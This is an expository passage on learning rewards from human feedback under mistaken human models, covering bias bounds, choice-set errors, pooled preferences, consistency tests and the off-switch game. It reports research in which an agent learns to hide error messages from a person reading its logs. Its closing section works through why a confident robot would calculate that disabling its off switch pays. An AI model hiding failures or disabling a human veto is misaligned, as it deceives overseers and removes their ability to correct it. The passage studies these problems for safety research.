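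Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence that two common biases can cause. If people discount the future by γ* and the model assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2·A·R_max·|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where A is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. A similar bound covers people who are wrong about how the environment works. These bounds shrink in proportion to the bias, but they are loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, the limit on the divergence is 27, compared with 0.13 in the earlier example of the person with a lawn penalty of 1.9 minutes.

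Their experiments were more encouraging. They recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players often crashed because they didn't account properly for gravity. The learner's human model was then changed in steps from a near-optimal pilot to this imitation. The error in the inferred landing position fell as the model improved, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the reward. However, the learner had only one parameter to infer, and the models tested were all mixtures of the same two policies.

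Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the learner's model of the person do no harm when feedback is unlimited and the learner can consider any reward function. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model still finds the right optimal policies if the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, however their mistakes are distributed. To rank all policies correctly, including the poor ones, the learner needs the person to follow the Boltzmann model exactly, apart from β. A learner that assumes people never err can't tolerate any departure from its model. The person who overlooks lawns doesn't meet even the weakest of these conditions, because they choose the worse route most often.

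*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) allows for small errors by measuring how differently two reward functions rank policies. For the Boltzmann model, it shows that the learned reward is within ε of the truth exactly when the person always behaves as the model predicts for some reward function within ε of their own. Someone with a lawn penalty of 3 who underestimates the damage by 10% meets this condition for a small ε, because they choose like a Boltzmann person with a penalty of 2.7. Someone who overlooks lawns does not, because they choose like a person with a penalty of 0, which reverses the ranking of the routes.

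They also proved that no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe. Suppose a route brings a gain of 950 points, then a loss of 1,000 one step later. Someone who discounts by 0.95 is indifferent to this pair, because 0.95 × 1,000 = 950. If the designers assume 0.96 and also use it to score the robot, the robot infers from the person's indifference that the pair is worth nothing, but it scores 950 − 0.96 × 1,000 = −10. If the gain and loss were both ten times larger, the same error in the discount factor would make the score −100.

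The same thing happens when someone is wrong about the environment dynamics. If a path is worth +1,000 when dry and −1,000 when flooded, someone who thinks it floods half the time is indifferent to taking it. If it floods 51% of the time, its expected value is −20.

These results seem to contradict the proportional bound, but they make different assumptions.

| | Hong and colleagues' bound | Skalse and Abate's results |
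|---|---|---|
| Reward functions considered | Those that meet the log-concavity condition | All of them |
| Best fit to the feedback | Unique | Any of the reward functions that fit |
| What counts as a large error | A large change in the parameters | A large change in how policies rank |

The first row matters because huge rewards that almost cancel out make a tiny error in the discount factor harmful. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the reward functions can remove such cases. For example, if only one event in the environment has any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policy is best. But a restriction like this protects the learner only if the person's true reward function satisfies it.

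The last row matters when someone is close to indifferent. Two people with lawn penalties of 1.49 and 1.51 minutes prefer different routes on the original street, but with β = 0.5 they pick the long route 49.75% and 50.25% of the time. Almost any error in the human model could make the robot confuse them. The error in the estimated penalty would be tiny, and choosing the wrong route wastes only 0.02 minutes, but the robot would rank the two routes in the wrong order, and its nEVD would still be 2. A certificate that limits regret in minutes would allow this mistake, but one that limits nEVD wouldn't.

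The proportional bound doesn't give the learner a certificate, because to use it the learner would need to know the divergence between its model and the real person. Hong and colleagues also note that a small error in θ doesn't guarantee low regret in a new environment, and that relying on the bound when log-concavity fails could lead to catastrophic mistakes without warning.

### Options the person never considered

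The robot also needs to know which options the person was choosing from. Suppose a person with R2 has never heard of the long route. They know only the short route and a worse one, which takes 4 minutes and crosses 3 units of lawn, so they pick the short one. A robot that assumes they turned down the long route counts each such choice as evidence for R1, at odds of 4.5 to 1.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) simulated this kind of error in four gridworlds with lava. They drew the person's real options and the robot's assumed options at random, 24 times for each type of error. The table gives the average regret compared with a robot that knows the real options.

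| Best option | Robot's list compared with the real one | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Some options missing | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Some options added | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Some missing, some added | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Some options added | 0.23 |
| Only on the robot's list | Some missing, some added | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every type of error, so most mistakes about the options did not change the robot's behaviour. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. In such cases the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list, so the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. In one example, a person could choose only between two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. That path was the longest on the robot's list and crossed the most lava,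 so the robot inferred that the person liked long journeys and lava.

The first two rows are mirror images. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would make the same choice from either list, and each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse, the average regret is exactly zero. Real mistakes may not balance out in this way. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the end. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, which produced a regret of 0.67.

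Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list, which makes the disastrous type of error less likely. This helps only a little in the delivery example. If the robot adds the 4-minute route to its list, each choice of the short route still favours R1, at odds of 3.5 to 1 instead of 4.5 to 1.

### When people see only part of what happened

People who compare a system's results may not see everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains chatbots on people's comparisons. In their model, a person sees some observations, forms beliefs about what might have happened, and compares the expected returns under those beliefs. A learner that assumes the person saw everything rewards whatever looks good to the person.

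Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy looks better, and people overestimate it by more.
- Overjustification: people underestimate the policy by less, but its true return is lower.

Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. Lang and colleagues prove that, if each state always produces the same observation, training this way gives a truly optimal policy or one that shows at least one of these faults. (The theorem assumes that the truly best policy is not also the best-looking one.)

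In one example, an AI agent installs software and the person sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the person isn't suspicious enough when the log shows no errors, the agent learns to hide its failures. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. If the person tends to assume that an empty log means the agent didn't try, the agent learns to produce long logs that the person would prefer not to read.

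One remedy is to include the person's beliefs in the human model. In simulations of these two examples, this led to the best policy in three of four settings where standard training had failed. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors.

Even if the learner knows the person's beliefs exactly, it can still fail because their answers may not contain enough information. Suppose a 2-minute delivery could have crossed the lawn or used a new footbridge, and the person, who sees only the delivery time, thinks both equally likely. Under R2 the lawn route scores −8 and the footbridge −2, so they treat the delivery as worth −5. They would give the same answers if both routes scored −5, or if the lawn route scored −2 and the footbridge −8, in which case the robot should cross the lawn. A fixed weight on minutes and the robot's list of two features would rule out these false alternatives, but if the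 reward model can score each outcome freely, the answers cannot distinguish R2 from them.

In general, Lang and colleagues show that the learner can't detect a change to the returns if the change averages to zero under the person's beliefs after every possible observation. If no such change is possible, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. As with Hong and colleagues' bound, the errors stay small only when the feedback determines the reward.

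### One reward function for a divided population

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one reward model to them, as if everyone had the same reward function. Suppose 55% of customers have R1 and 45% have R2, and the delivery robot pools their answers about the original two routes. With β = 0.5, the short route gets 53% of the answers. After 10,000 answers, the robot assigns R1 a probability of almost 100% and issues a certificate with that confidence. The certificate is false for the 45% of customers who have R2.

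Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey what a pooled reward model represents. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each option, a Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by their Borda score, which comes from an 18th-century voting rule:

Borda(y) = average over y′ of P(y over y′)

This is the chance that a random person prefers option y to a random alternative. Suppose the street also has a middle route that takes 3 minutes and crosses half a unit of lawn, and customers never make mistakes.

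| Route | Score under R1 | Score under R2 | Average share who prefer it to another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −2 | −8 | 55% |
| Middle | −3 | −4.5 | 72.5% |
| Long | −5 | −5 | 22.5% |

The pooled model ranks the middle route first, although 55% of customers prefer the short one. That is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on which routes people compared. The long route is nobody's first choice, yet without it the short route would win 55 to 45. Halpern and colleagues explain that language models make this problem worse because they produce many near-copies of the same answer, and the number of copies can change the scores. If the model must also compute its scores from a fixed feature map, it can even rank one answer above another that everyone prefers.

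Pooled comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. On the original two routes, the short one has the better average score, −4.7 against −5 for the other. If the customers who mind lawns considered a unit of lawn as bad as 30 minutes instead of 3, error-free answers would be the same, but the short route's average would fall to −29. Halpern and colleagues show that pooling noisy Bradley–Terry answers across different people also hides how strong each person's preference is.

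### Answers without a stable preference

Some answers may not reflect any preference. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should check for this before deciding how to combine people's answers. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and psychologists have found that people often construct a preference only when asked for one.

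Two data sets include cases where the same person rated very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which has ratings of chatbot answers, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, which has ratings of how harmful prompts are, 36% differed by that much. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

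PRISM contained 44 exact repeats with a gap of at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 57% of them showed no real preference, usually because the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. Another 32% seemed to reflect preferences people had constructed on the spot. These are shares of the inconsistent repeats, so they don't measure how common such answers are overall.

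Removing the least consistent people from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half rated harm 13 points higher on average. This shows that the inconsistency doesn't simply average out, but the consistent raters aren't necessarily right, since someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful will also look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent people produces better reward models.

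A certificate is unreliable when the human model treats answers as informative even though the person has no preference. If someone picks routes at random, the delivery robot should learn nothing from the answers, but it soon reaches 95% confidence in R1 or R2.

Designers can catch some of these cases with consistency checks, such as repeating a question later, rewording it, swapping the order of the options, or asking several questions about the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated questions would help. But these checks can't catch people who consistently interpret a question in an unintended way, or the person who always overlooks the lawn. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every check while answering different questions.

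One reply is that a better noise model could handle all this. Someone who picks the short route 75% of the time arguably has a weak preference for it, and a model with a separate β for each person and question could represent that. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences that people construct from relevant considerations. They object that such a model doesn't distinguish weak preferences from answers that depend on wording or have no basis. They also object that the bias towards lower harm ratings isn't symmetric noise.

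### Sufficiency without a single reward function

The definition of sufficiency assumes a single true reward function, R*. If people disagree, the designers have to say whose regret the certificate covers.

The robot could certify each customer separately, using other people's answers only as a prior and asking each customer questions until it is confident about that customer. This keeps the original definition, but everyone has to answer some questions, and the approach doesn't work for a chatbot that gives the whole public the same answer.

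Alternatively, they could require low regret for everyone at once. On the street with three routes, the middle route has a regret of 1 for people with R1 and 0 for people with R2. If the limit is 1 minute, the robot can certify that route for all its customers without knowing who has which reward function. If only the original two routes exist, either choice has a regret of 3 for a large group. More feedback about the population can't change that, so the robot has to ask the customer in front of it.

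To certify a policy for everyone, the robot needs to learn how reward functions vary across people. A distributional reward model is meant to do this by predicting a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. But one comparison per person isn't enough to fit it. If customers split evenly between the two routes, they might all be indifferent, or half might have R1 and half R2. Asking everyone the same question twice would help distinguish these cases. Indifferent people repeat their first answer 50% of the time, while a population divided between R1 and R2 does so 70% of the time when β is 0.5. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can identify the whole mix of preferences under certain conditions. Their results also rely on a human model, and people who remember and repeat their first answer would make the population look more divided than it is.

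A third approach, Nash learning from human feedback, drops reward functions and looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time over those of any other policy. Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many answers, even if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because the policy can choose among answers at random. A certificate could then limit how far below 50% the learned policy's win rate falls against its strongest rival. On the original street, though, a robot that always takes the short route would pass, despite the regret of 3 for 45% of customers.

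None of these definitions works for someone whose answer depends on how the question is worded, because no single R* produces their answers. The designers could require low regret under the preferences that each reasonable wording brings out, but they would have to decide which wordings are reasonable.

### Richer human models

Designers can also make the human model more realistic. Skalse and Abate describe models of people who discount the future hyperbolically, meaning that they are especially impatient about short delays, and of people who are sensitive to risk. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong human models caused large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them. (Learning the human model from the same feedback as the reward is harder, because a change in one can compensate for a change in the other.)

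A learner can consider more than one human model. Suppose the delivery robot treats β = 0.5 and β = 1 as equally likely. One choice of the long route then raises the probability of R2 to only 89%, and a second raises it to 98%. The robot asks at least two questions, and at most 4.7% of its certificates are false if either value of β is correct.

The robot can treat systematic errors in the same way. Suppose the designers think that 10% of people with R2 overlook lawns when they choose a route. Those people choose like people with R1, so the probability of R1 never rises above 91%, however often someone picks the short route. To reach 95%, the robot has to ask a different question, for example by showing the person a photograph of the lawn and asking whether they mind.

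## Whether a learner can detect a false assumption

That robot shows people a photograph because its designers already suspected that some of them overlook lawns. With enough answers, a robot can detect a false assumption from the answers alone, unless some reward function in its model predicts exactly the answers the person gives. In that case, no test of those answers can reveal the error.

A wrong β can be detected with enough answers. Suppose the designers set β to 1, the true value is 0.5, and the person has R2. In 50 answers about the original street, the person picks the long route about 41 times. The model predicts about 48, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the gap is about 4.5 standard deviations. Ten answers would give a gap of about two standard deviations. But with β = 1, a single answer makes the robot more than 95% confident, so it stops asking and never collects enough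 answers to reveal the error.

The person who overlooks lawns is a harder case, because they answer exactly like someone who doesn't care about lawns. Suppose a test flags 60% of the people who overlook lawns. Because the test uses only the answers, it also flags 60% of the people who really don't care, for whom the model is correct. Lowering the false alarm rate to 5% therefore lowers the detection rate to 5% too, however many answers the designers collect.

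Skalse and Abate express this generally. Let f(R) be the feedback that the learner's model predicts for a reward function R, and g(R) the feedback that a person with that reward function actually gives. If g(R*) matches no f(R), the learner eventually sees data that is impossible under its model. If g(R*) = f(R′) for some wrong R′, the learner settles on R′ and predicts the feedback perfectly.

The same mistake can be visible in one setting and invisible in another:

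| False assumption | Feedback | Can the answers expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| β is 1, and only R1 and R2 are possible | Original street | Yes: 82% pick the long route, not 95% |
| β is 1, and any lawn penalty is possible | Original street | No: a penalty of 2.25 minutes fits |
| β is 1, and any lawn penalty is possible | Original street and one where the long route takes 7 minutes | Yes, slowly |
| No feature for noise | Original street | No: R2 fits |
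| No feature for noise | Street with the paved route past the nursery | Yes: 88% pick the quiet route, not 27% |
| The person notices lawns | Any street, in an app that shows only times | No: R1 fits |

Extra hypotheses can therefore hide an error. When the robot is free to adjust the lawn penalty, it compensates for the wrong β by inferring a milder dislike of lawns. A second street helps reveal the error because the same penalty has to fit both streets. With the best-fitting penalty, the robot predicts that the person will pick the long route 90% of the time on the original street and 54% on the second, while the true figures are 82% and 62%. The robot would need about 100 answers on each street to see a gap of three standard deviations.

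### Comparing real answers with simulated ones

The standard tool for this is a posterior predictive check. A learner that already samples reward functions for its certificate can run one at little extra cost:

1. It draws a reward function from its posterior.
2. It uses the human model to simulate a person with that reward function answering the same questions.
3. It summarises the simulated answers, for example by counting choices of the long route.
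4. It repeats this thousands of times and finds how often the simulated summary is at least as extreme as the real one.

The check can only find errors that show up in the summary. Suppose β really is 0.5 and the person picks the long route 41 times out of 50, just as the model predicts, but all nine choices of the short route come at the end. If the answers were independent, the chance of all nine falling at the end would be about one in 2.5 billion. The person has probably changed their mind, and a check on the total would miss it.

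*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a closely related method to language models' choices between films. The summary is the share of film triples that form a cycle, in which a language model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The paper compares this share with the shares in data simulated from the fitted Bradley–Terry model and in choices made by coin flip. It also fits the Bradley–Terry model to some pairs of films and measures how well the fitted model predicts choices between the remaining pairs.

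### Recent tests of preference models

If the values are unconstrained, data on choices between two options can never contradict the Bradley–Terry model, because some gap in value fits any percentage. Data on three options can contradict it, because the gaps in value must add up. For example, if people pick A over B 82% of the time and B over C 82% of the time, then under the model they must pick A over C 95% of the time.

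Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, turn this kind of constraint into a formal test. They cover every model in which the probability of choosing i over j is F(wᵢ − wⱼ) for a known function F, and the Bradley–Terry model is one example. (*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) had given a test for that model alone.) The test finds the best-fitting values w and measures how far the observed choice frequencies are from the fitted ones. With n options and k comparisons of every pair, the smallest misfit that any test can reliably detect is proportional to

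1/√(nk)

To halve the smallest departure from the assumed model that the test can detect, the designers need four times as many comparisons of each pair. The error bounds hold however often the learner checks, so it can test after every batch of answers. But the test covers only pairs that people have compared, and Makur and Singh note that the data can't show whether the other pairs fit the model.

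A broader test covers any model with one fixed ranking and independent noise. In the example above, every such model implies that people pick A over C at least 82% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) checked this condition on the choices of language models and rejected it for nearly every combination of language model and data set. It didn't test people's choices, but developers often use language models as raters in place of people, and a reward model trained on such ratings assumes a single ranking.

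Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that a learner that fits the Bradley–Terry model to preferences that don't follow it will, with enough data, get the closest Bradley–Terry model. Closeness here weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. Suppose preferences run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each 82% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted scores are equal. If A and B meet more often than the other pairs, A comes first and B last, even though the preferences are the same.

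They also show that data can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly without reflecting how people choose. A developer can build comparisons by drawing one answer from a "good" generator and, independently, another from a "bad" one. Such data always satisfy the model, and an answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the good generator and its probability under the bad one. The data would pass Makur and Singh's test even if no person had compared any answers.

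*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests ways to change people's answers instead of the model. Participants who were taught about a particular preference model gave answers closer to it. This makes the human model more accurate, but the better fit is only useful if people still answer from their own reward function. Someone who has learned to compare routes by travel time would fit R1 very well but might still dislike a route that crosses the lawn.

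Richer feedback can reveal some errors. Suppose half of the customers rank the three routes short, middle, long, and the other half rank them long, middle, short. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. If the robot asks for complete rankings, the middle route always comes second, whereas indifferent people would put it there a third of the time. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two answers can't identify the hidden types in a mixed group of raters, and that rankings of three or more are necessary.

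Failing a test doesn't prove that the learner's policy is bad. Skalse and Abate cite Orsini and colleagues, who found observable differences between human data and data synthesised from the standard human models, so a test with a large enough sample would probably reject any model in use. The person with β = 0.5 fails the check by 4.5 standard deviations, yet the robot has correctly inferred R2. The person who overlooks lawns passes, although the robot learns the wrong reward function.

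### A robot that estimates how well it understands

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, build a check into the inference. Their robot estimates β together with the reward weights instead of fixing it. They scale the weights to length 1 so that values of β are comparable. If the most likely β is low for every set of weights, then none of the robot's hypotheses explains the person's behaviour well, and the robot can stop and ask, or ignore the input. Even without such a rule, a low β limits how much the input changes the robot's probabilities. At β = 0, every reward function predicts the same behaviour, so the probabilities don't change at all.

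On the street with the nursery, R1 and R2 both favour the route that the person avoids, so the best-fitting β is 0 and the robot would detect the false assumption. On the original street, R2 fits the person's choices with β = 0.5, so the robot would not detect it.

Twelve people then guided a real robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered 19 combinations of weights on three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop.

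| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β for 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low β for all weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High β for "avoid the laptop" in some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | One demonstration was unclear, but all 12 together gave the right weights |

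From the other starting position, some paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop, so avoiding the laptop was a good fit for those paths but the wrong explanation. Demonstrations that took the cup near the laptop gave a low β, and combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence in the laptop explanation. The opposite error occurred in the table task. The robot's ideal path dropped to the table at once and stayed there, but people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like noise.

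For corrections, the robot has to decide within moments whether to learn from a push. Bobu and colleagues estimate β from wasted effort:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would change the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. A straight push towards the table is an efficient way to lower the cup. Twisting the arm to keep the cup upright may also lower it a little by accident, but inefficiently, so β is low. The researchers used recorded pushes with known purposes to learn which values of β meant that the robot lacked the relevant feature.

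In another study with 12 people, this method gave significantly lower regret than a fixed β when the robot had no feature for what people were correcting, but there was no significant difference when it had the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the robot as better at the task or at understanding what they wanted. That makes sense because a robot that ignores a correction to the cup's angle still has no feature for that angle.

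Bobu and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong human model. They also warn that the method gets weaker as the robot considers more hypotheses, because one of them will usually fit any single demonstration. They suggest collecting more feedback from more varied situations, until no wrong hypothesis fits all of it.

### Learners that must check their assumptions

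Learning theorists have made such checks a formal requirement. Many fast learning algorithms are reliable only if their inputs follow a particular distribution, often a Gaussian. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, pair a learner of this kind with a tester that examines the data and says yes or no. The pair must meet two conditions:

- If the inputs do follow the assumed distribution, the tester says yes with probability at least 3/4.
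- If the tester says yes to some source of data with probability at least 1/4, then with high probability the learner's error on that source is within ε of the best rule in its class.

The tester must accept when the assumption is true, so it can't reject everything. It may also accept data that violate the assumption, as long as the learner still does well on them. The tester therefore doesn't have to establish that the data come from a distribution close to Gaussian in total variation, a strict measure of the difference between distributions. According to *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026), no test can establish this for an arbitrary distribution. Accepting data on which the learner does well also avoids the needless rejections of ordinary goodness-of-fit tests.

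Much of this work is about halfspaces, which are rules that label an input positive when a weighted sum of its features is above a threshold. They are relevant here because a person who has a linear reward function and never errs answers comparisons by such a rule, applied to the difference between the two options' features.

People make mistakes, so a learner would also want to test its assumptions about noise. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel and Klivans, 2025) presents the first efficient algorithm for this. For halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, it tests for noise that flips each answer with a probability that may vary from question to question but stays below one half. The Boltzmann model's errors are similar, though their probability approaches one half when two options are almost equally good.

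Goel and Klivans also found a case in which checking is much harder than learning. If the learner assumes that every answer is a coin flip, learning is trivial, because no rule can beat any other. But to certify its result, the learner has to establish that no halfspace predicts the answers better than chance, and they prove that this takes more than polynomial time.

*Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) describes such algorithms as "self-certifying" and reports rapid progress, including tests for whether the data have shifted between training and use. A shift test could detect that a delivery robot's new streets have more lawn than its old ones. It couldn't detect a change in nurseries, because the robot's data don't record them. These learners also certify only that they predict answers about as well as the best rule in their class. A learner that predicts the choices of someone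 who overlooks lawns meets that standard but misjudges what the person wants.

### Inferring biases and rewards together

Instead of testing a fixed human model, a learner could try to infer the model from the same behaviour as the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this fails without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). The argument runs as follows:

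1. Suppose the learner knows π completely, so that it can predict what the person would do in every situation.
2. Every reward function is compatible with π, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π.
3. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Whatever policy the learner adopts, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.
4. The learner might break the tie by preferring simple explanations, where the complexity of a pair (p, R) is the length of the shortest program that produces it.
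5. Running a pair's planner on its reward function produces π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. But a few lines of code turn π into a complete pair, for instance a planner that always outputs π and a reward of zero everywhere. Empty explanations like this are therefore among the simplest.
6. If a planner and R fit, so does the reversed planner with −R. Someone who perfectly maximises R behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises −R, and the second description is longer only by two minus signs.
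7. A pair that matches our own judgement of the person has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. That information isn't in π, so the pair we want is probably more complex than the empty ones.

Applied to someone who keeps picking the short route in the app, the argument allows all of these explanations:

| What the person wants | How they choose | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
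| Fast deliveries (R1) | They pick the best route | Take the short route |
| Fast deliveries and intact lawns (R2) | They overlook lawns | Take the long route |
| Slow deliveries (−R1) | They pick the worst route | Take the long route |
| Nothing | They pick the short route regardless | Either |

Steps 2 and 6 have proofs of a line or two and are hard to dispute. Step 5 depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but they have no agreed definition of a reasonable one. Step 7 is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that people even disagree with their own earlier judgements. But the main conclusion holds without step 7, because simplicity still can't distinguish R from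 −R. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help either, since a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce their behaviour in those too.

Christiano (2015), in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, had reached a similar view less formally. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and says that nobody knows how to get from this table to even a rough account of what the person wants. A perfect model of the person's behaviour only lets the learner imitate them. To do better, the learner has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and predictive accuracy, the usual standard for choosing between models, doesn't show that. He accepts that a simple model of human error is enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it is enough for designing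 a city.

### An attempt to learn biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn demonstrators' biases along with their rewards in simulation. They built 12 demonstrators for small gridworlds. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, some gave in to nearby temptations, and half also chose with some randomness. They modeled the demonstrator's planning with a neural network, so the learner could adjust both the planner and the rewards until they reproduced the demonstrations.

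They tested two ways around the impossibility result. In one, the learner knew the true reward function in 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks and used those to learn the planner. In the other, it knew none of the rewards and started from a planner that imitated an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and rewards together. The table gives averages over all 12 demonstrators. The prediction column covers new gridworlds with the same rewards but different walls.

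| How the learner got its planner | Share of the maximum reward | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal person | 67% | 59% |
| Assumed a Boltzmann person | 80% | 59% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 60% |
| Learned it with the rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86% | 61% |
| Learned it with the rewards, from scratch | 3% | 69% |

The learner that started from scratch predicted all 12 demonstrators better than the other methods did, but its inferred rewards were almost worthless. It earned the same 2.6% of the maximum with every demonstrator, which suggests that the planner had accounted for all of their behaviour and left nothing for the rewards to explain. A designer who chose between these methods by testing their predictions on new gridworlds would have picked the worst one, which illustrates Christiano's point.

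Shah and colleagues were also disappointed with the other results, and concluded that the neural network's errors outweighed the benefit of learning biases. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning calculation earned 98% of the maximum reward, while the learned planners earned about 87%. But the exact calculation averaged only 72% across all the demonstrators and fell to 9% for two of the noisy ones, so the results support learning more than their conclusion suggests. However, none of the demonstrators were human, and the learner relied on them having the same biases in every task.

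### Extra assumptions and other evidence

Because people infer each other's preferences all the time, Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share assumptions that go beyond the observed behaviour. No amount of observation can supply these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions because they specify which reward functions are plausible and what counts as roughly rational.

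A weak assumption can help a lot. Shah and colleagues started from an optimal planner, in effect assuming that people are roughly good at getting what they want, and this raised the reward from 3% to 86%. The same assumption rules out a customer who wants slow deliveries and always picks the wrong route. But it doesn't show whether a customer cares about the lawn. People who are roughly good at getting what they want may still ignore a lawn that the app doesn't show, so the robot needs a more specific assumption about what people notice, and its designers could get that assumption wrong.

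A learner can use tasks with known rewards to replace some of these assumptions with data. But like calibrating β, this method can miss a bias that disappears when the instructions mention lawns.

The learner can also use evidence about how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may be trying to win his money because her cards suggest she will probably win. Or she may be trying to flatter him by losing because his confidence suggests he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same call. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. But we would still have to work out which part of the procedure represents the cards, since nothing in her brain is labeled.

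The delivery robot's designers can get evidence more easily, because they can open the app and see that it doesn't show lawns. They could also add lawns to the map. If the person then switches to the long route, R1 no longer explains all of their choices. But the new map may have created a concern the person didn't have before, so the designers would have to decide which version of the app to go by.

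## What a learner should do after declaring feedback sufficient

A learner can pass every test on its own data and still issue a false certificate if a false assumption has no detectable effect on the answers. People can limit the damage if they can still stop or overrule the learner. But the learner's reason to accept a veto is the same uncertainty that led it to ask questions, and little of that uncertainty remains once it declares feedback sufficient.

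### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to maximise a person's reward but isn't sure what that reward is. The robot can act at once, announce its plan and give the person a chance to switch it off, or switch itself off.

Suppose the delivery robot plans to take the long route. If the person switches it off, a courier takes the parcel by the short route instead. Relative to that outcome, which scores 0, the plan is worth 3 under R2 and −3 under R1. If R1 and R2 are equally likely, acting at once is worth 0 on average. If the robot waits for the person's decision and the person never errs, the plan goes ahead only under R2, so waiting is worth 1.5 on average.

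The table shows how much the robot expects to gain by waiting instead of acting, after the person has chosen the long route in earlier questions (with β = 0.5).

| Earlier choices of the long route | Probability of R2 | Gain if the person never errs with the switch | Gain if β is 0.5 for the switch too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.14 | −0.41 |
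| 3 | 0.99 | 0.03 | −0.51 |

With a perfectly reliable person, the expected gain from allowing a veto equals the robot's expected regret. A robot that has certified a small regret therefore expects little benefit from a veto, unless its remaining doubt concerns a very serious mistake. With an ordinary person, the robot expects a loss from allowing a veto. The veto would be one more noisy answer, lowering the probability of R2 from 95% to 82%. The long route would still look better, so by its own calculation the robot should disable the switch.

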